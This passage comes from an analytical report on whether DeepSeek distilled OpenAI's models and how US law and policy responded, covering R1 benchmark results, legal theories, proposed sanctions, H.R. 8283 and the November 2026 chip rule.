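|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, with no examples to imitate | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| First intermediate version, after the opening examples and some training | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
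| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues blamed the drop on the small number of examples. The finished R1 was hardly better at competition maths than R1-Zero, though it was better at programming and far more helpful. If these results are accurate, copied reasoning examples contributed little to the maths ability that made R1 famous. The results don't show how much OpenAI's outputs might have improved V3, the model both versions were built on.

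Engineering skill explains much of V3's low cost. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so each training step takes far less computation than in a model of the same size that uses them all. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked the reported training time against this design and concluded that DeepSeek's figures were "if anything high". DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000. Distillation isn't needed to explain these costs, though it might still help explain why the models were so good for the price.

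Engineering talent also has limits as an explanation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argued that laboratories with the most computing power tend to make the most important discoveries, and saw no reason to expect those with less to innovate much faster. DeepSeek may have had more computing power than it disclosed. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. This claim is also hard for outsiders to check, and it concerns the latest model rather than R1.

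A company short of chips has good reason both to smuggle them and to distill, so the two explanations are compatible. Lambert described distillation as an indirect way to buy computing power, because the American provider's chips generate the training data and the Chinese developer pays for the answers.

The clearest test would be to stop distillation and see what happens to Chinese models. David Sacks predicted in January 2025 that preventing it would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models" (Fortune, 2025), but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicted no massive effect. Nobody has been able to run the test, since OpenAI says its defences have not stopped distillation. CNAS proposed a more controlled version, in which researchers would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. It estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars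 and require data that no outside analyst has.

### Hypocrisy and self-interest

OpenAI benefits if Congress believes the memo. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with products OpenAI sells, and government action against distillation could protect OpenAI's prices. One reader of *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge* (2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, called the memo an admission that OpenAI couldn't compete and needed its rivals banned.

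OpenAI's self-interest justifies more caution about the claims that depend on its judgment, such as whose accounts these were and what the outputs were for. It doesn't make the accusation false, because a company that really had lost its work to a competitor would have the same reason to complain and would also be the first to notice.

Critics accuse OpenAI and its American competitors of hypocrisy, saying they built their own models from other people's work without permission. After the disclosures of February 2026, Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security reported the remark and acknowledged that American laboratories had scraped the web in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service, and that copyright owners were suing over it. A Slashdot commenter, piojo, made the same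 criticism of OpenAI's complaint and added that DeepSeek had almost certainly paid for its access.

Lambert also raised the issue of consistent enforcement. Academics and small American developers worried in 2022 and 2023 about terms of service like OpenAI's, which forbid building competing models, but according to Lambert, no company took action against the smaller developers. American companies have also learned from DeepSeek. Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the 2025 research that applied reinforcement learning to language models. However, DeepSeek chose to publish R1, while OpenAI chose to hide its models' reasoning.

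Just Security's main reply was that disguised access is different from scraping. The Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions they knew about, whereas copyright owners can take American companies to American courts. That account figure comes from Anthropic's count for three companies, not from OpenAI. The distinction is real but less clear than it sounds. Another Slashdot commenter, vbdasc, recalled trying to block OpenAI from a web server while OpenAI used "increasingly sophisticated methods to evade detection". The anecdote is weak evidence because it is anonymous and has no logs attached. If it were true, OpenAI would have done to a website roughly what it accuses DeepSeek of doing to OpenAI's service.

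OpenAI's conduct affects how much sympathy it deserves, but not whether DeepSeek collected its outputs. The government also has its own interest in the matter. A Just Security article argued for action to keep American AI capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That reason applies whether or not OpenAI is innocent, but only if distillation transfers enough capability to matter, and the article conceded that the gain from any particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

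## How governments responded and what the law allows

In the February memo, OpenAI asked the US government to share intelligence about distillation campaigns, develop norms and best practices with the industry, act against the routers that hide who is sending requests, and limit adversaries' access to American computing and payment services. The first two measures would help OpenAI defend itself, while the others need government powers because OpenAI can't regulate a reseller in Hong Kong or the reseller's bank.

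John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, replied the same day in a statement that Bloomberg reported. He accepted the accusation as fact, as he had in April 2025, and described copying American technology as typical of the Chinese Communist Party.

### The legal position

OpenAI's clearest claim is for breach of contract, and Toner put the distillation that American companies had detected in the same category. But OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek agreed to its terms. If DeepSeek's employees bought access from a reseller, the reseller may be the one that broke the contract. Breach of contract is also a private dispute, not a crime, so politicians who call distillation theft need another law to support that claim.

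Trade-secret law might apply to distillation. US federal law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids others to acquire it by improper means. Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering does not. OpenAI sends its models' ordinary answers to anyone who pays, so it would struggle to call them secret. It has a better case for the hidden reasoning traces, which it withholds from every customer. Toner suggested that a court might also find improper acquisition of trade secrets if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security called it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

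The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to obtain information do not violate the Act merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A customer who openly buys answers from OpenAI and trains a competing model on them has therefore probably not violated it. Someone who uses false credentials to get past a block faces more legal risk. Just Security suggested that the Act might fit the conduct better than trade-secret law, and CNAS added that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud. In a criminal case, the use of aliases and routers would probably matter more than the distillation.

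Copyright law helps OpenAI less, because American courts require a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself is not protected. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in the output to the customer.

Even a strong legal claim is hard to enforce abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, according to CNAS. Just Security predicted that criminal indictments of people in China would be similarly hard to enforce. It therefore favored national-security powers, which the government can use without bringing a defendant to court.

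### Punishment, defence or restraint

Just Security and CNAS both want the government to penalise companies for distillation. At present, a company that gets caught loses some accounts and buys more. Just Security's proposal starts with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials can add a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. That standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and Just Security said the published record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appeared to meet it.

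Under Just Security's proposal, if the companies carried on, the president would declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block foreign transactions. The government would first bar American cloud providers from supplying the companies with computing power for training, and sanction the individual researchers and account sellers involved. Full sanctions on the companies would come last. Each stage would have clear conditions for lifting the pressure, since the aim is to change what the companies do.

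CNAS recommends full sanctions on the resellers first and the Chinese developers later. It also identified a serious gap in the Entity List, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat cloud computing or a model's answers through an API as items it controls. Listing DeepSeek would restrict its purchases of chips and other goods from American suppliers, but might not prohibit an American company from answering its API requests. CNAS wants Congress to close the gap with a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

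The case of Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, suggests that listing has limited effects. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named it among the companies distilling American models. According to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, the US standards agency NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Zhipu might have advanced faster without the listing, but the listing didn't stop its progress. Just Security noted that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

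Toner put defence first and did not want the government to treat distillation as the whole problem. American AI companies also lose secrets in other ways. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, over confidential files, many about the company's AI chips. Toner warned that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by restricting how American companies sell their products or by taking staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She recommended better security at the companies, more intelligence sharing with the government, and guidance from the Justice Department on antitrust law. Companies already share some information about distillation, but she had heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise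 them to limit what they share.

CNAS wants much of this too. A developer can spread its requests across OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only a fragment. CNAS proposed a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of suspicious activity. Two companies with matching hashes would know a campaign was under way without showing each other their customers' prompts. Even this is legally uncertain because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can disclose about customers, so CNAS asked the government to clarify that companies may share such signals.

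The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether defence is enough. Just Security called private defences "triage" because they leave the incentive to distil in place. That is true if companies can always buy new accounts cheaply, but defences reduce the incentive if they make each usable answer expensive enough to obtain. They also don't require the government to prove publicly who was responsible.

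The Chinese government, whose companies would bear the penalties, argues most openly for restraint. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and misusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, has argued that such restrictions also harm American companies.

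An unnamed source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, has tried since late 2025 to avoid blacklisting Chinese companies so as not to worsen trade tensions. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese news report, relayed the account. The concern is reasonable. Just Security, although it favours sanctions, acknowledged that China has already used export controls on critical minerals as a weapon and that the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

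The usefulness of open-weight models is another reason for caution. The House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance they want. The committees regard this dependence as a danger. Because of it, sanctions could also hurt American users, although companies that have already downloaded a model can keep running it.

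### What Washington did in 2026

On 22 April, Toner testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. She cited OpenAI's memo, so it reached the debate in Congress, but only as one of three company accounts.

The White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, the next day. Its author, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He committed the government to sharing information with American AI companies, which was OpenAI's first request, and previewed steps to hold the foreign entities accountable. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), Kratsios also judged in the memorandum that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws were inadequate against distillation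 on this scale.

Bill Huizenga and Moolenaar had already introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The bill names neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek, but Moolenaar chaired the committee that had received the memo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April.

The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, and the coordinated use of several accounts. Anthropic described similar evidence in February.

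The Secretary of State would have 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks and would then publish a list of attackers. Commerce and other agencies would have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, and the president could choose to impose sanctions. The required vote would cover only attacks that take place after the first assessment, so what DeepSeek did in 2024 or 2025 would not trigger it. The public list would cover attacks from the past year. The president could also impose sanctions for older conduct.

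The third part of the definition is very broad because a breach of a company's terms is enough on its own, and because it applies to foreign developers anywhere, not just in China. A start-up in Paris that trained a model on ChatGPT's answers against OpenAI's terms could qualify, but an American start-up that did the same could not. One reported concern is that private terms vary and can change often, which makes them a poor basis for federal sanctions. One suggestion is that Congress require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. With that change, the bill would still cover what DeepSeek is accused of, but it would protect much ordinary research.

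何 also reported that the bill requires too little evidence for the public list and could leave the government relying on AI companies' disclosures. The bill's introduced text partly supports this criticism. It bars the State Department from publishing companies' confidential information without their permission and does not require a public summary of the evidence against each name. DeepSeek could therefore appear on the list without outsiders being able to check the accusation.

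FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill in June because it saw distillation as a way around the controls on AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. It had still not become law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in the student magazine article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

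The administration already had the power to add DeepSeek to the Entity List but had not used it. In June Reuters reported that a committee of several government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The official case against DeepSeek was its alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The committee approved the listing before OpenAI sent its memo, so the memo can't have caused that decision, and the administration still had not completed the listing four months after the memo. 齐 reported that the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic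 and International Studies.

Officials were more willing to accuse companies publicly. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek and five other companies, and recommended defences. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than Toner made in April. In October members of both parties proposed a bill to have NIST develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The advisory and the bill correspond to OpenAI's requests for shared intelligence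 and best practices.

The Commerce Department's chip rule of 19 November had a different origin. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as part of a long effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power, at a time of concern that chips were being diverted to China. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

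The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as H100s, so a similar training run in an overseas data centre would be well over the threshold. OpenAI had asked for limits on adversaries' access to American computing, and the rule provides one. But it controls the chips a Chinese company can use for training, and does not stop the company from sending questions to an American model.

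On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published the results of an investigation, begun in April, into why American companies were adopting Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared the danger to that posed by Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. The committees found that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, and recommended penalizing those responsible. They had reviewed the September advisory and received classified briefings, so they may have seen better evidence than the public has, but their public finding goes well beyond what the companies' disclosures about DeepSeek support.

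### Signs of a slowdown in China

The first reports that the crackdown was slowing Chinese developers appeared in late November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

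These reports are the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when distillation becomes harder. If the source is right, American companies' own defences have already had an effect, which supports Toner's emphasis on them. But one unnamed person's account is weak evidence, and GLM-5.5 could have run late for other reasons, such as its very large size of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast about losing computing power and doesn't measure how much the company relied on distillation. Neither company's experience shows how much DeepSeek gained from OpenAI's models.

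Z.AI also kept releasing models. On 23 November it launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.
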